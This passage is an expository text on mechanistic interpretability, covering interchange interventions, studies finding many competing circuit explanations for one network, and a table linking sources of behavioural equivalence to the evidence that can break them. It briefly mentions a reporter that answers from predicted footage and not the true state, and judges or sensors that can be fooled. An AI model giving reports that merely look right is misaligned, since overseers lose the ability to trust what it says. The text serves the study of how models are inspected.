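Suppose a learner stores both bits of the four-state world and reports the left one. An examiner runs it on 00 but replaces the number for the right bit with the one from a run on 01. The answer is still 0, so the learner doesn't use that number for this task. If the examiner instead replaces the number for the left bit with the one from a run on 10, the answer changes to 1. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the idea behind this test, that a system carries out an algorithm if interventions on the system and on the algorithm have matching effects.

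In principle, the test could separate the two reporters in the SmartVault. If someone changed the predictor's record of the diamond's location but not the predicted footage, only the direct translator's answer would change. But they would first have to find that record, which is much of the problem the reporter was meant to solve.

### Many explanations for one small network

Even with complete access to a network, several explanations of how it works may remain possible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to report whether two bits differ, the task in the last column of the four-state table. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to search through nearly all the explanations that current methods would accept.

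They first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can do the task by themselves. They found 85 that never made a mistake. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as simple logical operations and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to work out whether two bits differ. An algorithm can check that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check for a 1 on the left only and then for a 1 on the right only. These methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

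As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had only one match, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four tasks. This fits the earlier result that more questions shrink an equivalence class.

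The equivalence problem therefore recurs among explanations of the same network. Fewer candidates remain than before, because an explanation must now match what happens inside the network as well as its answers. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simple explanations does not settle the choice either, because choosing the circuit with the fewest parts could not single one out.

### Whether the explanations really conflict

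Larger networks may have many circuits that differ only in harmless ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied sequence copying in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model should predict "D". The researchers repeated the search for circuits using common and rare tokens and found 75 circuits with different structures.

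These circuits did the same job. Connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks that did use different parts for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. They did not test for differences inside individual components, so there could be some there.

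Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement. He studied how GPT-2 small, an old language model, chooses the right name to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to". He varied seven choices an analyst must make when searching for a circuit, using only options from published work. He then converted each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves.

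Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2 percent of pairs of these statements differed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in the circuits' size. Among circuits with the same number of connections, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed about the location, compared with 38 percent for random circuits.

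Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable either. They got the same examples right barely more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, so many were poor explanations rather than equally good alternatives. The study is stronger evidence that current methods are unreliable than that one network has many good explanations, and it covers only one model and one task.

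Explanations also vary between models that perform equally well. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the random seed. Explanations for the same decision, such as refusing a loan, could contradict each other from one network to another. Averaging several networks made the explanations more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

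### What an inspection has to assume

Because a network may spread one fact over many units, researchers often perform an interchange intervention by applying a reversible map to the internal state, replacing one part of the result, and mapping it back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, including that different inputs lead to different internal states. A complicated enough map can then perform the algorithm's computation itself.

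Language models whose connections were still random passed every interchange intervention on the same kind of name task that Mahale used, even though they had learned nothing. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map may itself be useful evidence.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, but networks may store some facts in other ways. *Position* (2026) lists further assumptions that researchers seldom state. For example, they may assume that the parts they tested include every path by which information reaches the output.

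An untrained network that keeps all its inputs distinct preserves all the information in them, so its representation counts as accurate if any re-encoding is allowed, even though nothing in the network can use that information. To learn what a learner can do with a fact, an examiner has to limit how complicated the re-encoding may be.

Some philosophers would not expect a single explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that researchers should judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they help people understand, predict and change its behaviour. Often an examiner needs only one fact, such as whether a learner distinguishes 00 from 01, and can ignore other differences between the remaining explanations if they all agree on that fact.

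Inspecting a learner can reveal what it represents, but not whether the representation is true. An engineer might find that the freight planner represents lateness as persistent, but only sending a shipment down the avoided route could show that this is false. Beckmann and colleagues could judge the accuracy of the taxi model's map because they had the real map to compare it with.

### Assumptions built into the learner

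Designers can also build an assumption into the learner so that it favours the accurate representation. Suppose every bird in a set of photographs appears in the countryside and every car in a city. A network can label them all correctly using either their shapes or their backgrounds. If its design favours shapes, it will probably also recognise a bird in a street. But Teney and colleagues point out that colour or texture may be a better guide than shape for traffic signs and some medical images, so the same assumption could do harm there.

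A network that relies more on shapes and one that relies more on backgrounds both score 100 percent in training. A photograph of a bird in a street would distinguish them, but the evidence would come from the new photograph, not from the design.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the hidden factors behind a system are identifiable up to trivial differences. As with Koopmans's market, the factors are only as trustworthy as the assumptions, which need separate support, such as a measurement of how long patients stay infectious or knowledge of how the data were collected.

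The table matches each source of equivalence to the evidence that can break it.

| How the match arises | Evidence that can break it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding, as with the two learners that store room temperatures differently | None needed, because the read-out makes up for the difference | Someone who inspects the learner may misread its code |
| A false number that never affects the output, as with the boiler pressure | A measurement of that quantity, or a task that depends on it | Nobody may think to check it |
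| Merged states or futures | A new task or reward that depends on the difference | Other merged differences may remain |
| Offsetting errors in belief and valuation | A change in the stakes, or an inspection of the stored belief | The learner may distort the new stakes in the same way |
| A reversed planner and reward | An assumption about how people choose | No behaviour can confirm the assumption |
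| Situations missing from training | A test where the candidates disagree | The right candidate may not be on the list |
| Actions or variables that nobody has set | An intervention | It may be too dangerous or expensive |
| A sensor or judge that can be fooled | An independent measurement, or an inspection of internal states | The new measurement may share the fault, or the inspection may rest on a false assumption |
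| Faulty steps that lead to right answers | Scores for each step, and tests of whether the answer depends on them | The judge may not understand the steps |
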